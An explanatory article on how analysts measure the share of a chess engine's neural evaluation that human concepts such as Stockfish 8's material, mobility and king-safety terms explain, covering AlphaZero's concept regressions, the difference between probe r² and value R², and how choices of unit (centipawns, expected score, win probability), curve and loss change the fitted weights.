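# Measuring how much of a chess engine's evaluation human concepts explain: units, correlated terms and choice of positions

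## What it means to explain part of a chess evaluation

A chess engine picks moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and evaluating the positions it reaches. The evaluation is a number that estimates how well one side stands. For decades, engine builders wrote the rules for calculating it by hand, such as counting the pieces, adding something for pieces with plenty of squares to go to, and subtracting something for an exposed king. Since about 2020, nearly all the strongest engines have instead used a neural network, which returns a number without any breakdown. To get a breakdown, researchers often try to rebuild the network's number from the old hand-written terms. They then report the weight each term received, or the percentage of the evaluation that the terms reproduce together.

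### The network's value and Stockfish's terms

The best-known network-based engine is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in a preprint (Silver, 2017). It learned chess purely by playing against itself. Its network receives the current board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. Its two outputs are a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which gives one number between −1 and +1. DeepMind scored each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and trained the network to predict that result.

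The value of a position is this second output, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win for the side to move. A value of 0.30 corresponds to an expected score of 0.65 (add 1, then halve), with a draw counting as half a win. Different chances of winning can give the same value. For example, 65 wins and 35 losses in a hundred games average 0.30, and so do 30 wins and 70 draws. During a game AlphaZero also runs a search that calls the network on many positions, but attempts to explain the evaluation usually ignore the search and use the network's raw value for a single position. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, has the same kind of output, and its value head also learns from the final results of self-play games (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

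Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, used a purely hand-written evaluation until 2020, including in version 8 (2016). *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the project's announcement of its move to a neural network, describes the older function as a calculation from chess concepts that experts handcrafted and then tuned on the project's testing system. The function scores each concept and combines the scores into a total. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* contrasts this with AlphaZero, whose evaluation is a single number with no separate scores for concepts.

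Six of Stockfish 8's terms matter most here:

| Evaluation term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | the pieces each side has left, at preset values |
| Imbalance | corrections to the material count for the way particular piece types combine |
| Mobility | how many squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | the shelter around the king and its exposure to attack |
| Threats | pressure on weak or undefended enemy pieces |
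| Space | control of safe territory around the centre |

Stockfish scores a term for both sides and takes the difference. For most terms it keeps one figure for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and blends them according to how much material remains on the board.

Researchers use the word "concept" more broadly than a chess player would. A concept is any predefined function that returns a number for a position. One concept is whether the side to move has both bishops, with a value of 1 or 0. The difference in the number of pawns is another, and so is Stockfish 8's total evaluation. An evaluation term is a concept that comes from Stockfish 8's evaluation function.

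### Weights, residuals and R²

To explain the network's value by concepts, an analyst collects many positions, computes the concepts for each one, records the network's value, and looks for the formula that best predicts the value from the concepts. The usual formula is a weighted sum passed through a curve:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Nc_N + b)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the concept scores, $\hat v$ is the predicted value, and $b$ is a constant. Each weight $w$ is how much the sum rises when that concept's score goes up by one unit and the others stay fixed. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to +1, the same range as the value. Statisticians call a curve used this way a link function.

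As an invented example, suppose a fit on piece counts gives 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.0 for a rook, with a constant of 0.05. The side to move has an extra rook, and the opponent has an extra knight and an extra pawn. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the predicted evaluation is tanh(0.25), or about 0.245. If the network's evaluation is 0.40, the residual, which is the network's evaluation minus the predicted one, is about 0.155.

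A residual can have many causes. The side with the rook may have active pieces, which a piece count ignores, or the curve may have the wrong shape. The network may also respond to something players have no name for, and this possibility makes residuals interesting. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes the related point that people who study the engine only through human concepts can discover only the knowledge that humans and the machine share.

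R², or percent explained, condenses the residuals of a whole set of positions into one figure:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v-\hat v)^2}{\sum (v-\bar v)^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared residuals. The denominator adds up the squared distances of the network's values from their own average $\bar v$, which is the error of a lazy prediction that gives every position the same number. Four invented positions are enough to work it through:

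| Position | Network's value | Predicted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.13. The network's values average zero, and their squares add up to 0.66, so R² is 1 − 0.13/0.66, or about 0.80. An author would write that the concepts explain 80% of the variance, but readers can easily mistake this for a claim that the formula gets 80% of each evaluation right. For position B, the formula predicts three times the network's value. The R² also applies only to these four positions, because both sums are taken over them. On new positions, R² can be negative if the formula does worse than always predicting their average value.

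### The AlphaZero regression

The best-known fit of this kind is in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. The fit is now a historical case. The network dates from the first generation of self-taught engines, and the team wrote that sharing its code and weights was technically infeasible, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit on the same network. The design is still worth learning from because every choice in it is visible.

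The team took positions from the ChessBase archive of human games, removed duplicates, and used 100,000 positions to fit the weights and 30,000 to test them. For each position it computed the concepts and AlphaZero's value, then fitted the tanh formula by minimizing the absolute errors (an L1 loss, where most regressions use squared errors). It repeated this for snapshots of the network from different points in its million training steps, which showed how the weights changed as the network learned.

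One version of the model used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The team kept only positions in which at least one of these numbers differed, and divided every weight by the weight of a pawn. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* gives the values taught to beginners as three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The fitted weights came close to these values after about 128,000 training steps. Nobody had given the network the values, so the agreement is evidence about what a network learns from self-play.

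The other version used the six Stockfish 8 terms in the table of terms above. These come on different scales, so the team divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from position to position. The resulting standardised weights give the effect of a typical-sized change in each term. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights on material and space were the first to do so, at 2,000 steps. Those on king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 onwards. Imbalance gained a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon dropped back to roughly zero.

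The journal version bases the order in which the terms emerge on three training runs from different random starting points, with confidence intervals, which is much better than relying on one run. The earlier preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports a somewhat different order, so the broad sequence (material early, king safety and mobility later) is more reliable than the finer ranking.

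Kramnik's judgement gives some independent support, because he looked at games between snapshots of the network before he had seen the other results. He thought that the snapshot from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it handled material better, and that the improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 was mainly in king safety. This is one expert's reading of a few hundred games.

A rising weight also may not mean that a concept is becoming more important. Early in training, a network may give nearly every position a value close to zero. All the fitted weights must then be small, whichever concepts the value depends on, and they will rise together once the network's outputs spread out. Dividing by the pawn weight removes this common scale from the piece values, but the six standardised weights keep it. A rise in the mobility weight can therefore reflect a stronger response to mobility,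 larger evaluations in general, or both.

### Two different r² figures

The AlphaZero work also contains a regression in the opposite direction, and its score is easy to mistake for the share of AlphaZero's evaluation that human concepts explain. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know where in the network, and when in training, information about each concept appears, so they trained probes. A probe is a simple linear model that predicts a concept from the network's activations at one layer, the thousands of intermediate numbers that the layer computes. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and training snapshot, and scored the probes for numerical concepts by r² on 30,000 positions that the probes had not seen.

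The preprint's r² above 0.75 is for a linear model that predicts one concept, Stockfish 8's total score, from AlphaZero's activations. The model accounts for more than three quarters of the variance in Stockfish's score. The fit does not use AlphaZero's own value.

The two figures can differ widely. For example, a network's value could be the sum of Stockfish's score and an unrelated quantity with three times the variance, with both parts held separately in its activations. A probe would recover Stockfish's score perfectly, so its r² would be 1. But Stockfish's score would explain only a quarter of the variance in the network's value, so the R² of the value regression would be 0.25.

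Information in a network's layers does not always show up in its output. In AlphaZero, probes could recover imbalance from the early layers but not from the last shared layer before the value head, and imbalance had almost no weight in the value regression. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps, although the AlphaZero team still describes material as strongly indicative of the network's value. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's intermediate layers often contain the solution to a chess puzzle that the final output then drops. Their result concerns the choice of move, not the value, but it shows the same gap between layers and output.

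Neither the preprint, including its appendices, nor the main text of the journal article reports an R² for the value regression; they report its weights. The 75% figure comes from a different regression, so citing this work for the claim that human concepts explain 75% of AlphaZero's evaluation confuses the two. Sensible weights don't determine the R². Piece weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3 : 5 : 9 could come from a regression that explains nearly all of the variance in the network's value, or from one that explains a fifth of it but gets the average effect of each piece right.

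### Why researchers still use Stockfish 8's terms

Current Stockfish no longer contains the hand-written evaluation. After the network arrived in August 2020, the developers kept the old function, frozen from Stockfish 12 on, hoping it might still help the network or the search. It did not, according to their message on the change, which Next Chess Move reproduces as *Remove classical evaluation*. They describe the function there as probably the best of its class, but no longer important for playing strength. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code. The clean-up that followed the removal is dated 13 July 2023 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023).

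In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) studied when a computer assistant should step in and play a move for a human. To see which kinds of position prompted an intervention, they compared ten middlegame terms from Stockfish's evaluation across positions with and without one. For players rated around 800, the largest difference was in how often the enemy king was weak, at about 19 percentage points. They present this only as description. They chose these terms because they are structured and people understand them. They also write that modern engines such as Stockfish compute these features, but new Stockfish releases have not done so since 2023, so an analyst today needs an old version or a reimplementation.

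Nobody has replaced the list because an old release still scores any position with very little computation, under names that players recognise. A network evaluation has no named parts to use instead. McGrath and colleagues also chose version 8 because it let them relate their findings to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's chess by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

In a result of this kind, "human concepts" means the features that Stockfish's programmers found useful for winning engine games around 2016, tuned to work with Stockfish's own search. A plan that a grandmaster would immediately mention adds nothing to the explained share if no term captures it. Narayanan and colleagues have separate terms for pawn structure, passed pawns and the bishop pair, but the six-term AlphaZero regression has none of these, so a percentage measured with one list of terms does not apply to the other.

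### What the analyst has to choose

The AlphaZero regression could have given different results with the same list of concepts. The team took its positions from human games, and the engine's own games would contain different imbalances in different proportions. It gave each term a single weight, but material and imbalance both depend on which pieces are on the board, so some of the credit could go to either. It also used tanh and absolute errors when it could have used a straight line and squared errors.

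It also used the network's value directly, on the scale from −1 to +1. Chess players more often see evaluations in centipawns, nominally hundredths of a pawn, and converting the value into centipawns before fitting gives different weights and a different R² for the same network and positions. The choice of unit comes before the others, since a curve, a loss and a percentage all need a target in some unit.

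## Choosing the unit: centipawns, expected score or win probability

The network's value and the expected score are the same quantity on two scales, so fitting either gives equivalent results. Win probability is a different quantity because it leaves out draws. Centipawns are even further from the network's value. AlphaZero's network does not output them, and converting its value into centipawns requires a curve that someone has fitted to a particular set of games or chosen for convenience.

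### Two curves from centipawns to chances

The chess website Lichess converts Stockfish's centipawns into a percentage when it reviews a user's game. Lichess publishes the formula:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\cdot\,cp}} - 1\right)$$

This simplifies to 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208·cp)). Despite its name, Win% behaves as an expected score. At zero centipawns it is 50 for both sides, and if these were win probabilities there would be no draws. The blog post *Exploring the python-chess module* also treats it as White's expected score. Lichess converts centipawns to Win% because losing 300 centipawns matters much more in a level position than in a won one. On its curve, a drop from 0 to −300 lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.25, while a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers it only from 0.975 to 0.93.

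Stockfish has a model of its own, which gives the probability of a win:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}}$$

Here $x$ is the internal score, the raw number the engine uses before it displays anything. The parameter $a$ is the internal score at which Stockfish wins half its games, and $b$ sets how gradually its chances rise around that point. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ gives the probability of a loss, and the remainder is the probability of a draw.

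Both parameters depend on how much material is left. The online tool *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains the count: a pawn is 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, summed over both sides, which makes 78 for a full board. The model's reference point is 58, for example a position where the queens and one pawn on each side have gone. With $t$ as the material count divided by 58, the parameters of 1 September 2026, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces them, are

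$$a = -142.721t^3 + 372.352t^2 - 340.711t + 415.235$$
$$b = 5.938t^3 + 15.613t^2 - 30.578t + 69.639$$

At the reference point $t$ is 1, so the coefficients add up to about 304 for $a$ and 61 for $b$. On a full board $a$ is about 283, and at a count of 17, the lowest in the fit, it is about 344. Stockfish displays $100x/a$ centipawns, so a displayed 100 corresponds to an estimated 50% chance that the engine wins, as the Stockfish FAQ explains.

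For example, a displayed evaluation of 50 centipawns at the reference point corresponds to an internal score of half of 304, or 152, and the exponent $(a-x)/b$ is about 2.5. The win probability is then 0.075 and the loss probability is less than 0.001, which leaves 0.924 for a draw. The expected score is 0.075 + 0.924/2, or about 0.54. The table shows the same calculation for three evaluations, with Lichess's curve for comparison.

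| Centipawns | Stockfish: win | Stockfish: draw | Stockfish: expected score | Lichess: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.075 | 0.924 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.997 | 0.68 |

The Lichess and Stockfish curves nearly agree at 50 centipawns and then separate. Lichess's curve reaches 0.75 at about 298 centipawns, compared with 100 for Stockfish's.

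### Whose games the curve describes

Stockfish's developers fitted the September 2026 parameters to about two million games between versions of the engine of almost equal strength. About half of the 109 million positions came from drawn games. Two copies of Stockfish rarely give up a small advantage or lose from a level position, and at a score of zero the model gives a 98.7% chance of a draw. An advantage becomes large enough to win somewhere around one pawn, and at two pawns the engine almost always wins. The expected score therefore stays near one half for small advantages and then rises steeply.

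Human players make mistakes in both directions, so their results change much more gradually with the evaluation. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the developer of Lichess's curve, describes the data behind it. The data came from games played in June 2022 with a time control of at least eight minutes, in which both players were rated 2300 or more. Removing losses on time, abandoned games and very short games left 75,000 data points.

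Stronger humans have a steeper curve. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the blogger jk_182 analysed about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points. The same type of curve fitted best with a coefficient of 0.007545, about twice Lichess's, which gives expected scores of 0.59, 0.68 and 0.82 for the three evaluations in the table. The curve overestimated the results of players who were three or more pawns ahead. An arctangent curve, which flattens out more slowly, did better there.

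Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) give similar evidence for weaker players. They sort more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000 into blocks of 100, and plot each block's average result against its evaluation. An S-shaped curve fits almost perfectly, but it levels off about 0.025 short of 0 and 1, because even hopeless positions sometimes bring a draw or a win. The notes point out that positions from one game share a result, so treating them as independent overstates how good the fit is. They also stress that the slope depends on the players' rating. Anyone who converts centipawns to expected score therefore has to choose a rating level.

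AlphaZero's network learned from games between copies of itself, so an expected score of 0.75 applies to players of its own strength. That score does not predict how a human would do from the same position. Two networks of different strength can also give different values to a position while agreeing about which side stands better.

The two curves may also use different centipawns. In the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, the replies say that the site's centipawns are the same as Stockfish's and that only the players whose games produced the probabilities differ. But Lichess's data come from June 2022, and Stockfish changed the unit in November of that year.

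### How the centipawn has drifted

Before the change, Stockfish divided its internal score by 208, the value of an endgame pawn in the old hand-written evaluation, and multiplied by 100. This stopped making sense once a neural network supplied the score. According to the developers' message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), the evaluation was changing quite a bit from release to release, and the score needed for an even chance of winning rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. Since the patch, the engine has divided by the score that wins half the time, so an even chance of winning is always displayed as 100 centipawns.

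The developers have refitted the curve several times since. The constant was 361 later in November 2022 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859*, 2022). It rose from 372 to 377 in March 2025 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054*, 2025) and rose slightly to 385 in January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). The September update lowered it to 304.

| Date | Internal score that wins half of Stockfish's games | Centipawns displayed for it |
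|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 | 113 |
| June 2021 | 240 | 115 |
| April 2022 | 279 | 134 |
| July 2022 | 348 | 167 |
| November 2022 | 361 | 100 |
| March 2025 | 377 | 100 |
| January 2026 | 385 | 100 |
| September 2026 | 304 | 100 |

The reference point also changed. Stockfish's *WDL model*, a guide to the fitting scripts, defines 100 centipawns as an even chance of winning at move 32 and offers material count only as an option. The 2025 and 2026 fits use a material count of 58 instead.

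If Lichess has kept its 2022 coefficient, its curve applies to centipawns as Stockfish defined them then. An evaluation that Stockfish now displays as 100 would have appeared as between 134 and 167 in the spring and summer of 2022. The curve gives 0.62 to 0.65 for those values, compared with 0.59 for 100. This correction is inferred from the dates and closes only part of the gap to Stockfish's 0.75. jk_182 doesn't give the Stockfish version used in the grandmaster comparison, so some of the doubling of the coefficient there could also come from the unit.

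The September 2026 change raised the displayed value of an internal score of 152 from 39 centipawns to 50. An analyst who regressed the displayed scores on piece counts, once before the change and once after, would find every piece worth about 27% more, although according to the commit message the patch affects only the displayed centipawns and win, draw and loss figures.

The constant could have fallen because newer versions produce smaller internal scores for the same positions, or because they win more often from the same score. According to the message, which gives no cause, the games came only from versions since 19 August, so something around that date may have changed the scale. The constant alone can't show whether the engine now judges any position differently. To find out, an analyst has to run both versions on the same positions and compare their scores after undoing the scaling.

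The displayed unit has been much steadier than the internal one since 2022. At the reference point, a displayed 50 centipawns meant a 6.5% chance of winning with the March 2025 parameters and 7.5% with the September 2026 parameters, while the internal constant fell by almost a fifth.

Anyone publishing a result in centipawns should therefore give the engine version (or the exact commit, for a development build), the network file and the conversion constant, or all the coefficients if the conversion depends on material. They should also specify whether the score came from a search or from one evaluation of the position. Stockfish's curve is fitted to search scores that engines reported during games, so using it on the network's immediate output is an approximation.

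### Leela's conversion

Leela Chess Zero starts from the other end. Its network produces a value or a set of probabilities, but the standard protocol between engines and chess programs expects centipawns, so the developers had to invent a conversion. Chess for All Ages (2019) records an early one:

$$cp = 290.68\,\tan\big(3.0962\,(s - 0.5)\big)$$

where $s$ is the expected score. Ajedrecista, in *Long analysis of some opening positions*, quotes a later version from Leela's technical documentation, written in terms of the value $Q$:

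$$cp = 111.71\,\tan(1.5621\,Q)$$

Neither formula comes from counting how often games end in a win. Each is a smooth curve that stays fairly straight in the middle and shoots upwards near certainty. The effect of switching from one to the other is large:

| Value | Expected score | Early formula (cp) | Later formula (cp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 45 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 284 | 111 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1,620 | 671 |
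| 0.99 | 0.995 | 7,608 | 4,587 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 12,800 | 12,800 |

In the later formula, a step of 0.01 in the value equals less than 2 centipawns from a level position and more than 8,000 at the top of the scale. In the forum thread *Knight equals 48 pawns?* (2019), Larry Kaufman, who works on the engine Komodo, called such scores nonsense, though he had no objection to converting win probabilities into pawns, which Komodo also does in one of its modes. Under the early formula, 48 pawns corresponds to a value of about 0.976, or an expected score of about 0.99. That is quite reasonable for an engine with an extra knight, so the absurdity comes entirely from the conversion. The later formula turns the same value into about 24 pawns.

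Version 0.30.0, from July 2023, added another score type. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes it as following the new convention in which +1.00 means a 50% chance that White wins. The same version can adjust the network's win, draw and loss probabilities for a chosen playing strength. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* finds a lower drawing rate throughout the same game after setting the strength to 2800. This adjustment has to be off to get the network's own value, and any report of Leela's centipawns has to give both the score type and the version.

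### Mate and tablebase scores

Engines that search also return some scores that do not measure an advantage. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported a score of 200.00 pawns or just below when its search finds a forced way into an endgame that a tablebase (a database of solved endgames) lists as won. The score is lower the further away that endgame is, so 199.50 means that the engine can force it in 25 moves. Forced checkmates also get special scores.

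Very large scores, such as those for tablebase wins, distort a regression on centipawns. Suppose 999 positions have scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 150, and one more has a tablebase score of 20,000. That one position accounts for about 95% of the variance, so R² depends almost entirely on how well the concepts predict its score.

Analysts usually cap the scores or convert them to a bounded scale. Stockfish's earlier win model capped them at 1,000 centipawns in either direction, in a line of code that Konrad Franz Hüttner quotes in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*. In *Statistical interpretation of search and eval scores*, the engine author jdart describes passing the whole range, mate scores included, through an S-shaped curve with a suitable scaling factor.

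Any cap on centipawn scores is arbitrary, and the same cap corresponds to different expected scores for different kinds of player. At 1,000 centipawns, Lichess's curve for human players still gives the losing side 2.5% of the points. Stockfish's curve for engines already reaches 0.997 at 200, so with a cap of 1,000, scores between 200 and 1,000 differ widely but predict nearly the same result. The report of a fit should give the cap and the number of positions that reached it. A certain win is 1 on the expected-score scale, which is one reason to prefer that scale when a position set contains many decided games.

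### What a single number loses about draws

Leela's developers replaced the single value with separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine gained this output in February 2019 (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023), and all networks since July 2019 have it (Leela Chess Zero, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020). *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* gives an example with 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand games, which makes the value 0.395 − 0.281, or 0.114. A far more drawish position can have the same value, although a player would find the two very different to play.

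In two drawn games from an engine tournament, a single number near zero would describe most positions, but Leela's estimated probability of a draw differed between the games. In one, Stockfish displayed 0.0 for every move from move 22, while Leela put the probability of a draw below one half until move 50 and gave both sides solid winning chances. In the other, Leela evaluated the position as a dead draw from early on.

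Analysts can recover the win probability from Leela's value $q$ if they also record the draw probability $d$, using the formula that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give:

$$P(\text{win}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d)$$

With the figures above, (0.114 + 1 − 0.324)/2 recovers the win probability of 0.395. AlphaZero outputs a single value without a draw probability, so this formula can't give its win probability. Stockfish displays win, draw and loss probabilities, but it calculates all three from one score and the material count, so they don't include a separate estimate of how drawish the position is.

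Even Leela's draw estimates depend on the network. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) lists typical draw estimates at default settings from 0.43 for one older series of networks to 0.65 for recent ones. A concept that appears to explain win probability in one network may partly be explaining that network's tendency to predict draws.

### A comparison that the unit distorted

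Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines without needing to know the correct evaluation of any position. They took pairs of positions that should score the same, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped, and counted how often an engine's two evaluations differed by more than a threshold. They ran Leela with a search of 400 positions per evaluation and gave Stockfish 15.1 enough search to match Leela's strength.

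Leela reports values from −1 to +1 and Stockfish reports centipawns, so comparing them requires a common unit. Centipawns suit this poorly because the change from −200 to 200, a likely loss to a likely win, is the same size as the change from 200 to 600, where both scores are likely wins. Stockfish's own model can instead convert its scores to win, draw and loss probabilities, and subtracting the probability of a loss from that of a win gives a value between −1 and +1.

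For mirrored positions, 0.4% of Leela's pairs differed by more than 0.05, compared with 25.0% of Stockfish's. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Leela gives exactly 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's model rounds a sufficiently likely win up to certainty. This stretches the differences between Stockfish's evaluations, which Fluri and colleagues say at least partly explains its larger number of extreme failures.

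On Stockfish's curve with the September 2026 parameters, changing the converted value by 0.05 takes about 42 centipawns from a level position but only 4 from a position that is one pawn up. The same small disagreement in centipawns can therefore count as a failure in one position and go unnoticed in another. Scores of 50 and 150 centipawns are 0.33 apart in value under Leela's later formula and 0.85 apart on Stockfish's curve.

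The study has no run with a common conversion, so its figures don't show whether a difference comes from the unit or from a real difference in consistency. Its comparison of Stockfish's network with the old hand-written evaluation is safer because both went through the same conversion. However, that conversion was not made for the hand-written scores, since the developers had refitted the model in June 2021 to games with the neural network, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (2021).

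### The case for each unit

Centipawns are familiar to chess players, who know what it means for a bishop to be worth three pawns. Advantages measured in centipawns also add up, and Stockfish 8's evaluation is a sum of terms, so a weighted sum of concepts is a natural model for a target in centipawns. However, the meaning of a centipawn depends on the engine and its version. For a network like AlphaZero's, the analyst has to convert the output to centipawns with a curve, and the fitted weights and R² then depend partly on that curve.

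Expected score, the value the network was trained to predict, needs no conversion. It is bounded, so a certain win cannot outweigh the rest of the sample. However, the effects of concepts are not additive on this scale. An extra rook changes the expected score a lot in a level position and hardly at all in one that is already won, so a plain sum of concept terms fits badly at the extremes and the model needs some nonlinearity.

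Win probability is the easiest unit to explain and suits questions such as whether an attack makes a win more likely, but it treats a draw like a loss. In Stockfish's model, both sides of a level position have a win probability below 1%, so a defender who escapes from a lost position into a certain draw gains almost no win probability.

For a study of what a value network has learned, the raw value is the best default, and centipawns can be added afterwards if readers want piece values on a familiar scale. When only centipawns are available, as with many archived Stockfish analyses, the analyst should convert them with the model for the exact engine version that produced them, if one exists. Lichess's curve instead estimates how human players would score from the position.

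## Choosing the curve and the loss

After choosing the unit, the analyst needs a formula that converts concept scores into that unit, and a loss, which is the rule for penalising the formula's errors. Published fits differ on both, so two analysts can start from the same network, concepts and positions and report different weights.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula is a straight line, in which each unit of a concept adds a fixed number of centipawns. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson fit a straight line to the evaluation of Stockfish's network, with the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts. They divide the queen's weight by the pawn's to get the queen's value in pawns. They used the fit to compare versions of the network trained with certain positions left out. The queen's value was about half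 a pawn lower in the version trained without positions in which only one side had a queen. A straight line is a reasonable first choice there because Stockfish's evaluation isn't confined to the range from −1 to +1.

The second formula fits a straight line to the network's value. Its weights are easy to read, since a weight of 0.1 means that one more unit of the concept adds 0.1 to the value, or five points in a hundred games. But a straight line has no upper limit, so it may predict a value above 1 for a side with two extra queens.

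The third formula passes the weighted sum through tanh, as in the AlphaZero regression. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives a reason for this choice besides the range of the value: AlphaZero's value head also ends in a tanh. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the value head applies its tanh to a number the network computes from its own features, and that number need not be a weighted sum of human concepts.

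### Tanh and the logistic curve

Analysts who work with expected score usually use the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the same curve as tanh on a different scale:

$$\tanh(x)=\frac{e^{x}-e^{-x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}}=\frac{1-e^{-2x}}{1+e^{-2x}}=2\sigma(2x)-1$$

Expected score is (value + 1)/2, so if the value is tanh(S) for a weighted sum S, the expected score is σ(2S). A pawn with a weight of 0.2 in the tanh fit has a weight of 0.4 in the logistic fit, and the ratios between pieces stay the same. Every error in expected score is half the error in value, so under squared or absolute error the two fits give the same curve, with the same R². If the weights of a tanh fit and a logistic fit differ by anything other than this factor of two, the fits used different losses or different data.

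Lichess's conversion from centipawns to win percentage, rescaled to a value between −1 and 1, is tanh(0.00184·cp). Suppose one analyst inverts it to turn the network's values into centipawns and then fits a straight line, while another fits a tanh to the raw values. Both use the same family of curves, but they can get different weights because errors in decided positions count far more in the centipawn fit.

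### What a straight line does with decided positions

Suppose the network's value is exactly tanh(0.2x), where x is the material difference in pawns. For positions with differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the network gives −0.38, −0.20, 0, 0.20 and 0.38. The straight line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 0.19 per pawn, close to the 0.2 in the formula.

Suppose the sample also includes two decided positions, one with a side ten pawns ahead and one with it ten pawns behind, which the network values at 0.96 and −0.96. The old line would predict 1.9 and −1.9, and the squared errors on those two positions would dominate the loss, so the best line flattens to a slope of 0.10. It now gives 0.10 for a one-pawn advantage, which the network still values at 0.20. A tanh fit would return a coefficient of 0.2 for either sample.

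The tanh shrinks the apparent values of the heavy pieces most. If a pawn adds 0.2 inside the tanh and a knight, rook and queen have their textbook values of 3, 5 and 9 pawns, then one extra pawn, knight, rook or queen from a level position gives a value of 0.20, 0.54, 0.76 or 0.95. Reading these as piece values gives 1 : 2.7 : 3.9 : 4.8, so the queen appears to be worth about half its textbook value.

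A similar pattern can appear in centipawns. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish 17 evaluate more than half a million positions from grandmaster games with and without each piece, and took the change in evaluation as the piece's value. Relative to the pawn's median value, the medians were 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. They suggest that this is because Stockfish's evaluation has been calibrated to win, draw and loss probabilities since version 15.1, so further losses matter less to a player who is already a piece down.

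The flattening is plain in their data, but the calibration probably doesn't cause it. The calibration divides the internal score by a number that changes slowly with material, which rescales the evaluation without bending the curve. The network's training is a more likely cause, though this is an inference. According to the forum post *TL;DR*, chess programmers generally pass a network's output through an S-shaped curve before taking the squared difference from a target that mixes a search score with the game result. With that loss, a network gains almost nothing by distinguishing a won position from a completely won one. Whatever the cause, a straight line may not fit centipawns even though they have no upper limit.

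### One set of predictions, two values of R²

In this invented example, a formula predicts centipawns for five positions, and Lichess's curve converts both the predictions and the network's evaluations into expected scores.

| Position | Predicted (cp) | Network (cp) | Residual (cp) | Predicted score | Network's score | Residual (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.091 |
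| 2 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.591 | 0.500 | −0.091 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 0.751 | 0.813 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,500 | 600 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.031 |

In centipawns, the squared residuals add up to 390,000. The network's evaluations average 500, and their squared distances from that average add up to 1,420,000, so R² is 1 − 390,000/1,420,000, or about 0.73. In expected score, the two sums are 0.0214 and 0.1651, so R² is about 0.87.

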